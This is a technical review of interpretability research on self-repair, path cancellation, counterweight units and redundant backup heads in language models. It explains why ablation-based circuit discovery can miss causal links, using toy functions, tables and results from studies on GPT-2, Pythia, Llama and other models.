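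| | $x$ | $f$, erasure | $y$, erasure | $f$, self-repair | $y$, self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Half ablated | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Fully ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The erasure function is ordinary path cancellation. The first route from $x$ to $y$ has a coefficient of 1, the second has a coefficient of −1, and both are active before any intervention. In the self-repair function, the second route is inactive until something disturbs $x$. A full ablation leaves $y$ unchanged in both cases, but a partial ablation can distinguish them.

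McGrath and colleagues measured compensation by summing the changes in the direct effects of all later layers. Compensation was strongest at middle depths, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32 it was also very regular, and a linear fit to the layer's direct effect on each prompt explained 92% of the variance in compensation. Almost all the compensation at that depth came from MLPs erasing less, whereas attention layers had a larger role earlier in the network. The most predictable compensation in the study therefore resembles the erasure function, in which the opposing path was already present.

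Self-repair doesn't require dropout, since it occurs in Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained without dropout. Wang and colleagues had guessed that backup heads exist because dropout favors networks with spare components. Dropout may still encourage self-repair.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads instead, using a million tokens of ordinary training text for most of their models. They defined self-repair as the part of the logit change that the head's own lost contribution doesn't account for:

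$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, and an ablation reduces this direct effect to zero. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. A negative result for such a head would mean that the ablation had also made later parts of the model contribute less to the logit.

Rushing and Nanda found that many heads in the later layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models showed self-repair on average. But self-repair could offset most of the effect of ablating a head on one token and hardly any on the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. For some heads with a substantial direct effect, the direct effect on a token was almost useless for predicting what ablation would do there. Rushing and Nanda concluded that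 self-repair is unlikely to have one simple mechanism.

One mechanism they did identify is what they call anti-erasure. Suppose an early part adds $x$ to a logit and a later part responds by adding $-0.7x$, for a net contribution of $0.3x$. Removing the early part also removes the later part's response, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$, and the formula gives self-repair of $0.7x$. They require that the early part cause the later part's response. If a third part drives both, ablating the early part leaves the later part's $-0.7x$ in place, so there is no self-repair.

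Small sets of neurons account for much of the self-repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the top neuron in the last MLP made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the top neuron was rarely the same one. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens. A graph of average effects could easily miss such neurons, since each matters on only a small share of the text.

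### Compensation from normalisation

Some compensation involves no later head or neuron at all. Before a model computes its logits, a normalisation step (LayerNorm or a close relative) divides the final residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its size. Ablating a head usually shrinks the stream, so the divisor falls to some smaller $S'$ and every remaining contribution counts for more. Rushing and Nanda derive the result for a head with nothing but the normalisation after it:

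$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

A small change in the divisor is enough. If the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$. This is almost the same change as in the example above, even though no other part of the network has responded to the head's removal.

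Pythia models offer a clean test of the normalisation's role in self-repair. Attention and the MLP in each layer run in parallel, so only the normalisation comes after a head in the last layer. Ablating these heads still produced self-repair. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the normalisation's divisor shrank in 91% of cases with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

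Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. Their calculation divides the compensation from normalisation by the head's direct effect, not by the total self-repair. If self-repair restores only part of the direct effect, the share due to normalisation would be larger than 30%. They also count negative percentages as zero, which raises the average, and cap percentages at 100%, which lowers it. The figure is only a rough indication, which is how they present it.

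Compensation from normalisation also appears much larger when a researcher scores a single logit than when they score the difference between two. Suppose the strongest rival token in the example has a logit of 12, to which the head contributed nothing. After the ablation, normalisation raises that logit to 12.24, so the gap between the two tokens' logits shrinks by $0.21 + 0.24 = 0.45$, which is nearly the head's whole contribution of 0.5.

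### Why the violation is approximate

Self-repair weakens a part's total effect on the output but rarely removes it, so interventional faithfulness fails only approximately. If later parts restore 70% of a loss, a part with a direct effect of 1 logit still has a total effect of 0.3 logits. This counts as a near-violation only if the threshold for a negligible effect is above 0.3. An exact violation would require perfect compensation across the prompts, which neither study found. The measure-zero argument applies only to exact cancellation, so it doesn't rule out a 70% offset.

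Compensation can also put parts in the wrong order. With a threshold of 0.35, a part with a direct effect of 0.4 and no compensation would get an arrow to the output, while one with a direct effect of 1 and 70% compensation would not, because its measured effect would be only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda think this is a limited problem for circuit discovery, because a few parts matter so much more than the rest that even a large fractional loss won't push them below the threshold. They expect mistakes among borderline parts and in cases where compensation is complete or excessive. This seems right for finding the main parts of a circuit, but it is less reassuring about missing arrows, because researchers decide which arrows to leave out among the borderline parts.

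The arrows between internal parts are easier to find than the arrow to the output. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, they could clearly see the change in layer 20. A method that records only the final logit misses this evidence.

### Ablation as a dose

A full ablation compares only two states of a part, present and absent, so it can't show whether a compensating part switches on after the loss or was already opposing the removed part. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* by changing the strength of a signal in steps.

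Four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) classified statements as true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. Only pairs that the model classified correctly were kept, which left between 478 and 598 pairs per model. The score is a margin, the average logit of the correct answer's tokens minus the average logit of the wrong answer's tokens.

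Their units are single neurons, single output channels of attention heads, and directions from factorising a part's weight matrix. In each model, they found one or two neurons, called the core, that account for much of the verdict. Replacing the core's activation with its activation on the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's total margin.

The core's activation on a statement is $a(x)$, and on its partner $a(x')$. Let $m$ be the midpoint between them and $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. The dose $\lambda$ says where on the line through these values an experimenter has put the core:

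$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta, \qquad \lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the model intact. At 0 the core no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at −1 it has the partner's value. The formula on the right gives the dose for any value $v$ that an ablation inserts.

Conventional ablations can give unintended doses on this scale. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 3. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −1.5, which inserts an exaggerated signal for "false" instead of just removing the original signal. On the false statement, zero is a dose of +1.5, which strengthens the signal that the ablation was supposed to remove. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the reference set is balanced, but Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1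 for pairs with similar activations. Resampling from similar prompts is roughly equivalent to choosing a dose of 1 or −1 at random with equal probability.

At each dose, they measured how much a later unit $r$ contributed to the verdict. They replaced its activation with the value it took on the partner statement, where they had dosed the core in the mirror-image way, and recorded how much of the margin disappeared. Within the range from −1 to 1, the contribution roughly follows a straight line:

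$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

At a dose of 0, the core is identical on both statements, so whatever $r$ still contributes, $\text{own}_r$, must come from information that reached it by other routes. The slope $\gamma_r$ describes the core's effect on the verdict through $r$. A unit with a positive slope, which Ahmad and colleagues call a relay, passes on the core's signal. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, which opposes that signal.

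A neuron in the last layer of Mistral has an own term of −0.393 and a slope of −0.398. It lowers the margin by 0.79 in the intact model and by 0.39 at a dose of 0, and its contribution is almost zero at a dose of −1. The slope is the same throughout, and the neuron already opposes the core in the intact model. A deletion study would nevertheless report that the neuron compensated for the loss of the core.

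Of the 81 units downstream of a core, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then predicted the contributions at ½ and −½. The predictions explained 65% of the variance in Mistral, 80% in Gemma and about 90% in Llama and Qwen. At doses below −1, the responses level off and the lines no longer fit.

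These results are evidence against a sudden switch, but they don't establish that the relationship is a straight line. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the results at the held-out doses better than the fitted line did, and a curve through the three fitted points did better still. However, the curvature is small, and including it changes the estimated slopes by less than their standard errors.

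The weights partly predict the sizes of the slopes. For each unit, Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the vector the core writes to the residual stream aligns with the weights the unit reads it with. The rank correlation between this alignment and the size of the slope ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. The alignment doesn't predict the slope's sign, and it misses influence that works by changing attention patterns. It also correlates with a unit's overall contribution in the intact model about as well as with the size of the slope, so it may partly pick out units that matter for the verdict in general.

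In a similar test on the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. Head 11.10 was a clear exception, because its response reversed direction within the tested range.

### Counterweights as cancelling paths

A counterweight gives the core two opposing routes to the answer. Let $\beta$ be the core's influence on the margin through all routes that bypass the counterweight, and let $g$ be its negative influence through the counterweight. The total effect is $\beta + g$. The toy network with $B = -2A$ and $Y = 5A + B$ has the same structure. Ablating $A$ lowers $Y$ by 3 instead of 5, so Rushing and Nanda's formula gives a self-repair of 2, although $B$ follows the same equation before and after the ablation.

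The core's total effect is therefore smaller than its direct effect even in the intact network. "Self-repair" and "path cancellation" here describe the same fact, and the word "repair" wrongly suggests that the ablation caused it.

In the same study, cancellation almost completely hides one link. A neuron in layer 24 of Mistral has an own term of +0.095 and a slope of −0.093. Its average contribution in the intact model is about 0.002, so a researcher who swapped its activation between true and false statements would conclude that it plays no part in the verdict. With the core at a dose of 0, the contribution is 0.095, and at −1 it is 0.19. Information about whether the statement is true reaches the neuron with one sign through the core and with the opposite sign by other routes, and the two nearly cancel.

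The share of units with a reliable slope and the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for other neurons or tasks. Ahmad and colleagues used one true/false task and chose only units whose output strongly promotes or suppresses words such as "true", "false", "lie" or "wrong". These 81 units are a small and unusual sample of the hundreds of thousands of neurons in each model.

The way the study chose cores also kept it from finding the most serious violations of faithfulness. A neuron qualified only if swapping its activation clearly damaged the verdict, which is a test of total effect. A neuron whose counterweights completely cancelled its effect would have failed that test.

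All 18 units with reliable slopes in Llama are counterweights, but their slopes are very small, the strongest being −0.032. That unit's contribution changes by about 0.06 between the intact model and a full swap of the core, while the swap lowers the margin by about 2 on each statement. In Qwen, the strongest counterweight's contribution changes by 2.3, and the swap lowers the margin by about 5. Counterweights could plausibly hide a substantial part of the core's effect in Qwen, but hardly any of it in Llama.

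Ahmad and colleagues don't claim that every compensating part is a counterweight. A part with almost no response to the core in the intact model could become active after an ablation, as in the self-repair toy function. They found no clear case among their units, but their results don't rule out such cases elsewhere.

They reject normalisation as an explanation of what they saw. In three of the four models, they measured how the size of the final residual stream changed with the dose, and calculated that this could explain at most 4.5% of one prominent unit's response. In half of the cases, normalisation should have moved the contribution in the opposite direction to the change they observed. Several of these units also went from a negative contribution to a positive one, which a change of scale can't cause.

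This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's 30%. Deleting a head tends to shrink the residual stream, whereas swapping the core's activation replaces it with one of similar size. The two figures also measure different things, since Ahmad and colleagues calculated only the change in a single unit's contribution. Increasing the scale by 2% changes a contribution of −1 by only 0.02, but adds 0.3 to a logit of 15. Their limit shows that normalisation doesn't produce the counterweights' responses, but normalisation can still matter in an ordinary ablation study, and they recommend controlling for it there.

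### Copy suppression

The best-understood opposing component is attention head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had noticed that it makes the correct name less likely in their task, which seemed strange. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains this behavior by examining the head on ordinary text.

Given "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers tend to predict "love" again because it has just occurred. When the model is about to predict a word that already appears in the text, head 10.7 attends to that word and lowers its logit, which in this case makes "war" more likely. The head's weights fit this account. For 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token makes it one of the ten that the head suppresses most. When McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except this mechanism, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions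 remained.

On the name task, head 10.7 suppresses "Mary" as it would any other copied word. Ablating the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so the head attends less to the name and stops suppressing it. McDougall and colleagues estimate that heads 10.7 and 11.10 together account for 39% of the self-repair by later heads after this ablation. Most of the rest comes from dormant backup heads, which start copying the name.

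The suppressing heads also compensate for each other. If head 10.7 is ablated, the copied word is still a strong prediction when it reaches head 11.10, so head 11.10 suppresses it more. Ablating head 10.7 can therefore understate how much suppression that head normally does.

Copy suppression makes opposing paths look less like a defect of particular circuits. A graph of the name task alone would show a head that works against the right answer for no apparent reason, and a search that kept only helpful parts would drop it. Over the whole range of text, though, the head improves the model's predictions. But late layers can also suppress the wrong thing. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) describes models whose late layers reduce the probability of the correct answer when the models count characters. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last attention layer lowers that probability by about 9 percentage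 points on average, and the last MLP lowers it by another 8. These figures come from reading out the model's prediction layer by layer, so they show that late parts oppose the answer, but not that those parts respond to the ones that produced it.

### Opposing contributions across whole models

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured opposition in 18 models, six trained by Oskin and twelve by other developers. The method uses weights and recorded activations, without training an auxiliary network. It splits the predicted token's logit into contributions from every MLP neuron and every channel of every attention head, then adds up the positive and negative contributions separately. In the median model, the negative contributions came to seven times the net total, which means about eight units in favour and seven against for every unit of net logit.

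This doesn't mean that seven eighths of the causal influence in a network cancels in the way that hides arrows. A negative contribution compensates for a positive one only if it responds to it, and a sum over a single run can't show that. Oskin found that the opposing contributions are spread thinly over a huge number of parts. When two candidate tokens competed, the contributions against the losing one were no different from those against any other token. Oskin attributes most of these opposing contributions to the network keeping its residual stream organised, and found no rival circuit behind them.

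The apparent size of a circuit depends heavily on whether positive and negative contributions are allowed to cancel. In the model that Oskin studied most closely, 53 parts were enough to reach 90% of the net contribution to a typical prediction, but reaching 90% of the total absolute contribution took 23,971. Cancellation was more severe among the inputs to internal neurons than at the output, which is a reason to be more careful with missing arrows between features than with missing arrows to the output.

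Oskin's removal experiments give more direct evidence of compensation. If contributions added up, removing a set of parts would lower the logit by the sum of their contributions. When Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 strongest parts from the same model, the logit fell by only 42% to 50% of that sum. The remaining parts and the normalisation compensated for the other 50% to 58%. McGrath and colleagues found more compensation, 70%, at middle depths, but they removed whole layers, whereas Oskin removed scattered parts.

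Normalisation distorted the same measurement much more in other models. On the released GPT-2, the ratio of the actual to the predicted drop was negative when Oskin used raw logits. Oskin therefore recommends measuring damage by the gap between the scores of the predicted token and the highest-scoring alternative.

### Why training might produce compensation

Training rewards good predictions from an intact network, so it is unclear why a network would use parameters to resist ablation. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that this resistance may help during training. If an update occasionally breaks part of the network, a network that tolerates the damage will keep its performance. They call this "natural dropout", but nobody has shown that updates break parts often enough to matter.

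For counterweights, a simpler explanation is that the opposition is useful in itself and self-repair is a side effect. McDougall and colleagues consider a few possible uses. One is to limit overconfidence, since a confident wrong prediction adds a lot to the loss while extra confidence in a right one reduces it only a little. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 tipped GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident, so the head does reduce the model's confidence, though it may have formed for another reason. It might also correct early heads that copy words too strongly, or offset a tendency to repeat the current word in models that use the same matrix to embed input tokens and score output tokens. Pythia models use separate matrices and still have a weaker form of copy suppression, so this last use can't be the whole explanation.

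The idea about eager copying implies an order of events in training, and *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) provides relevant evidence. The paper tracked performance on the name task during the training of Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Early on, all three went through a period of favoring the wrong name, the one that occurs twice. After 2,000 steps, the smallest model chose correctly only 32% of the time, although its predictions of ordinary text were steadily improving. The same dip appeared in nine further training runs with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights.

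Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the error to a set of heads that copied the repeated name. Replacing those heads' outputs with an average improved the preference for the correct name in every model. Head 8.9, which suppresses the repeated name in the finished 160-million-parameter model, was practically inactive at this stage. It gave less than 1% of its attention to the second occurrence of the name. A thousand training steps later it gave 85%, and the model was recovering.

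Dahiya and Blondin also copied the finished head's weights into the early model, changing nothing else. The logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85, closing about 35% of the gap to its final value. In the larger models, the same change closed 68% and 41% of the gap. The later part therefore learned to correct an existing error, so training could select for opposing paths without ever rewarding resistance to ablation. Dahiya and Blondin leave open why copying comes first. Their experiments also don't show that the suppressing head responds to the copying heads, since it could be detecting the repeated name independently.

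Rushing and Nanda favour a more general explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, each layer treats the residual stream as a draft of the answer and tries to reduce the remaining error. Suppose the right logit is 8, and each of three layers adds half of whatever is missing:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Final logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Layer 1 ablated | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

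Layer 1 contributes 4, but removing it lowers the total by only 1, so the later layers make up for 75% of the loss. They do this without detecting any damage. Layer 2 always adds 4 minus half of what layer 1 wrote, so its contribution falls linearly as layer 1's rises, like the responses that Ahmad and colleagues measured. The example also shows that a later layer can offset an earlier one while still contributing positively to the answer.

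Some heads contribute less when their own output is already present in their input. Rushing and Nanda found this in one GPT-2 Medium head when they scaled up its output and fed it back into its input, but other heads contributed more under the same test. Heads that perform basic operations, such as attending to the previous token, don't seem to benefit from self-repair.

A pure version of the hypothesis also conflicts with McGrath and colleagues' finding that early layers have large total effects and almost no direct effect on the answer. If every layer halved the remaining error, the total effect of removing a part with $n$ layers after it would be only $0.5^n$ of its direct effect, and early layers would have almost no total effect. Iterative correction can therefore describe only some of what the later layers do, after the early ones have supplied information that no later layer can replace.

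## Redundant causes and dormant backups

A counterweight hides a cause by opposing it, but a cause can also look unimportant because a second cause is enough to produce the same effect. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and a common example is a firing squad. If two bullets would each have killed the prisoner, the prisoner would still have died if either one had been missing, but not if both had.

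The difference between overdetermination and cancellation affects which experiments can find the hidden arrow. In the three-variable example, where two routes cancel, raising or lowering $X_1$ has no total effect on $X_3$. With two redundant causes, removing one when both are present does nothing, but supplying one when neither is present produces the effect.

### The OR gate

The simplest case is an OR gate, where $Y$ is 1 if $A$ or $B$ is 1, or if both are.

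| Start | Change | $Y$ before | $Y$ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A = B = 1$ | Remove $A$ | 1 | 1 |
| $A = B = 1$ | Remove $B$ | 1 | 1 |
| $A = B = 1$ | Remove both | 1 | 0 |
| $A = B = 0$ | Restore $A$ | 0 | 1 |
| $A = B = 0$ | Restore $B$ | 0 | 1 |

Suppose that $A$ and $B$ both copy an earlier signal $X$, which is 1 on some prompts and 0 on others. If we overwrite $A$ with 0, $Y$ still equals $X$ on every prompt, so a graph built from removals has no arrow from $A$ to $Y$. If we overwrite $A$ with 1, $Y$ becomes 1 even on the prompts where $X$ is 0. We can't tell from recordings alone whether $A$ affects $Y$, because $A$ and $B$ never differ in them.

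The problem is milder when the two causes vary separately. If $A$ and $B$ are independent fair coin flips, $A$ is the only active cause on a quarter of the prompts, and removing it changes $Y$ there. The average effect over all prompts is then 0.25, which is smaller than the true influence but not zero.

Many discovery methods rely on gradients, so it helps to have a smooth version of the gate:

$$Y = 1 - (1 - A)(1 - B), \qquad \frac{\partial Y}{\partial A} = 1 - B$$

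The gradient with respect to $A$ is zero when $B = 1$, and by symmetry the gradient with respect to $B$ is zero when $A = 1$. A method that takes gradients in the intact model therefore gives both causes a score of zero, although together they account for the whole output. When $A = B = 0$, each gradient is 1.

Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of steps between a baseline and the intact values. If $A$ and $B$ rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient with respect to $A$ falls from 1 to 0 and averages ½, so each cause gets half the credit. But if only $A$ moves while $B$ stays at 1, the gradient is zero at every step, so the average is also zero.

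### Removing and restoring activations

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe circuits as combinations of three gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER sums them. For each gate, they compare two directions of activation patching. Removing puts a corrupted activation into the clean run, and restoring puts a clean activation into the corrupted run. The table shows which inputs a researcher finds by testing them one at a time, with the others left at their starting values.

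| Gate | Removing finds | Restoring finds |
|---|---|---|
| AND | All inputs | None |
| OR | None | All inputs |
| ADDER | All inputs | All inputs |

Most discovery methods look for edges whose removal has an effect. Gradient-based estimates test each edge with the others intact, so they miss both arms of an OR gate. A greedy search such as ACDC makes its deletions permanent. It deletes the first arm because doing so has no effect, then keeps the second because deleting that one too would break the gate. Methods that learn a mask over the edges also keep one arm, because the circuit needs one to match the model and a second would make the circuit larger without improving the match. Which arm survives depends on the search order or on the mask's initial values.

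A circuit can therefore have perfect circuit faithfulness while including only one input of each OR gate. Researchers can detect the missing inputs by deleting the whole circuit from the model, because the behaviour partly survives if any of those inputs remain. Chen and colleagues measure this as completeness. They show that the smallest complete circuit needs every input of each OR gate but only one input of each AND gate, since losing one input disables an AND gate.

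They checked these predictions on a one-layer transformer with two heads, each of which outputs a constant of 1. Applying $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ to the sum $x of the heads' outputs makes an OR gate ($\mathrm{ReLU}$ replaces negative numbers with zero). When the methods used removal, ACDC and a mask-based method found one of the two heads, and a gradient-based method found neither. All three found both heads when they used restoration.

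Their combined method runs both tests and adds the two effects, which requires little extra computation. They tested it on GPT-2 small with three tasks (the name task, naming a later year, and grammatical agreement) and circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Deleting a circuit found by the combined method did more damage than deleting one of the same size found by removal alone. Repeated runs of the combined method also produced more similar circuits. For 1,000-edge circuits on the name task, two runs of the mask-based method differed by about 90 more edges, on average, with removal alone than with the combined method. The increase was 22 edges for ACDC and 5 for gradients. Some of the instability of extracted graphs probably comes from searches finding different inputs to the same gates.

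Chen and colleagues also use the two tests to label edges. They assign an edge to an AND gate if only removal finds it, to an OR gate if only restoration finds it, and to an ADDER if both do. When the search is greedy, removal keeps one arm of an OR gate and restoration finds every arm, so the kept arm appears in both circuits and is mislabeled ADDER. The labels also depend on the sizes of the two circuits, which Chen and colleagues set equal.

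Their measurements don't establish how common redundancy is, because the proportions of AND, OR and ADDER edges depend heavily on the search method. ACDC found about equal numbers of each. OR edges were much rarer with gradients and with learned masks, and learned masks also found few AND edges. In all cases, replacing an ADDER gate changed the output more than replacing an AND or OR gate did.

In the known circuit for the name task, the inputs to an OR gate nearly always did the same job. For example, several induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, fed into the same later head. The inputs to AND gates usually did different jobs. OR gates also tended to connect nearby layers, while ADDERs spanned the longest distances. We would expect this if OR gates represent spare copies of a function, but the evidence comes from one circuit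 in a small model.

### Backup name movers

The most thoroughly studied redundant parts of a language model are the backup name movers in GPT-2 small, the heads that take over from the name movers. Researchers have documented eight, all in the last three layers. Like the name movers, they attend from the end of the sentence to the indirect object, giving it 19% of their attention on average, compared with 3% for other heads.

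In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the two groups hide each other's effects. Their prompts all use one sentence template, and in the intact model the correct name leads by 2.57 logits. They removed heads by setting their outputs to zero.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate effects on the margin | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
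| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. For a random set of the same size, the joint effect is about equal to the sum. About half of the margin remains without the eleven heads, so the redundancy extends beyond them.

Gong and colleagues also identified where the compensation comes from by calculating how much each group of heads contributes directly to the margin before and after removing the name movers.

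| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

The backups triple their contribution but make up for less than half of what the name movers contributed. The other heads, including the suppressing heads 10.7 and 11.10, together compensate just as much by changing from opposing the correct name to slightly supporting it. Two mechanisms therefore hide the name movers' contribution at once, and an experimenter who sees only the small drop of 0.28 can't tell them apart.

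Gong and colleagues tested whether the backups' response matters by removing the name movers and freezing the backups at their outputs from the intact run. The margin fell by a further 0.57.

### Why the intact model can be uninformative

Gong and colleagues prove that it is impossible to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part of an intact model using only the part's activation, the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, and the effect of ablating the part alone.

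Their proof constructs an example. Let $q$ be 1 while the primary part is present and 0 once it is gone. A backup $b$ and an irrelevant part $n$ both have an activation of 1. The logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + [\,q + (1 - q)\,a_b\,]\,w$$

where $w$ is the direction in which the primary part pushes the logits. The activation $a_n$ doesn't appear in the formula. While $q = 1$, the bracket equals 1 whatever $a_b$ is, so both parts have a gradient of zero and an ablation effect of zero. Any score computed only from these quantities must give them the same value. After the primary part is removed, the bracket equals $a_b$. Ablating $b$ now deletes the whole contribution $w$, and ablating $n$ still does nothing.

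The bracket is the smooth OR gate again, since $q + (1-q)a_b = 1 - (1-q)(1-a_b)$. The formula is symmetric in the two inputs, so removing the primary part while the backup is present also has no effect. The researcher makes one of them "primary" by choosing to remove it first.

The proof shows that such cases are possible, and it applies only to those three kinds of information. Other evidence from the intact model can identify backups. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers, the backups were near the top. Ranking heads by their attention to the indirect object worked even better, but a researcher would have to know to look for it.

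### Conditional co-ablation

The method that Gong and colleagues propose measures each part's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen primary set $S$. Let $z_0$ be the intact logits, and let $z_M$ be the logits after removing the set $M$. For a candidate $u$, the two effects and the score are

$$\delta_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}, \qquad \text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u)$$

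The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits as the variance of the change over the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's token probabilities and averaged over prompts. A change that raises every logit equally counts as zero because it leaves the predictions unchanged. A head that matters equally in both conditions also scores zero, however important it is.

The change in a part's effect, $\delta_{u|S} - \delta_u$, contains every interaction between that part and the removed set. With one primary part $s$, it equals

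$$\delta_{\{u,s\}} - \delta_u - \delta_s$$

where $\delta_{\{u,s\}}$ is the effect of removing both. For the OR gate, this is $1 - 0 - 0 = 1$. With several primary parts, the change also includes interactions among three or more parts. These can offset one another before the method measures the size of the total, so a low score doesn't prove that there are no interactions.

For GPT-2 small, the method scores 141 candidate heads with 283 ablated runs over the prompts, far fewer than testing every combination would take. It doesn't require the correct answer to a prompt, but a researcher has to supply the primary set.

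### How well it finds the backups

Gong and colleagues compare methods by ROC-AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen head that isn't a backup. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Score | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablation effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
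| Ablation effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Variation with the name movers' output, intact model | 0.93 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Attention to the indirect object, intact model | 0.96 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two conditions. The gradient-based score reached 0.665 in the intact model, and subtracting its intact value from its value after the removal raised this to 0.938.

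An average over all rankings can overstate the result. Only four of the eight backups were in the top eight of the conditional ranking, and about six were in the top twenty. Some of the other highly ranked heads may be backups that nobody had documented, but the labels aren't enough to tell.

The labels may also be circular, because the original researchers identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list without removing anything, selecting heads that attend to the indirect object and copy names but contribute little in the intact model. Three of the five heads on this list were documented backups. The method scored 0.983 on the list, while ablation in the intact model scored 0.444.

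Removing other heads that do similar damage does not expose the same heads, so the result depends on which heads are removed. This was tested with the 16 sets, out of 5,000 random sets of three heads, that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the task and in how far they shifted the output. Removing these sets gave an average ROC-AUC of only 0.40. The normalisation does not explain the result either, because the ROC-AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983 when the normalisation's divisors were held at their intact values.

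They then tested whether the method could fill a gap in a circuit. They measured how much each circuit's margin changes when it loses the name movers. A circuit's incompleteness is the difference between this change and the full model's. A circuit without the backups scored 0.47. Adding the top eight heads from the conditional ranking reduced this to 0.24, while adding eight random heads raised it slightly to 0.50.

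This improvement alone doesn't show that the method chose the right heads. Choosing eight heads by their effect after the removal, without subtracting their effect in the intact network, reduced incompleteness further, to 0.18, although only one of them was a documented backup. Gong and colleagues therefore removed the heads the method chose together with the name movers, and compared the margin on each prompt with the margin after removing the documented backups. They describe the match as close, but the margins differed by an average of 0.99 logits, compared with 1.24 for random heads. The whole output distributions matched better than the margins did.

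### Beyond the name task

The method is harder to test on other circuits because nobody has labelled their backups. Gong and colleagues tried it on eight models outside the GPT-2 family, including Pythia-160M and Gemma, Qwen, OLMo and Llama models, which had to predict a repeated sequence of random tokens. In all eight models, removing the four strongest induction heads plus ten heads from the conditional ranking did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as removing the same four plus ten random heads.

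That comparison doesn't show that the ten heads were dormant, because heads that already matter in the intact model would also beat random ones. The method did more damage than taking each model's next ten induction heads in only five of the eight models. On average, it did about as much damage as the best gradient-based score from the intact model (6.7 times the damage from random heads, against 6.9). The large advantage on the name task therefore didn't carry over to this one.

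They also measured repair directly, by freezing one head at a time after removing a primary set. They tried four kinds of primary set, with three forms of prompt for each. The conditional score correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. On these tasks, the score only weakly predicts which heads compensate.

### Dormant backups or standing counterweights

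Ahmad and colleagues describe the same GPT-2 circuit differently. In their dose experiment, they varied the signal from two name movers, heads 9.6 and 9.9, and measured ten later heads. They label seven of the ten as backups, and five of those seven behaved as counterweights.

Both descriptions can apply to the same backup. In the smooth OR gate, suppose that $B = 1$ and the primary part has strength $A$. Removing $B$ then lowers the output by $1 - A$. This effect is linear in $A$ with a slope of −1, so $B$ is a counterweight by their definition, even though it contributes nothing when $A = 1$. A backup can therefore be dormant when the primary part is at full strength and still respond continuously as that part weakens.

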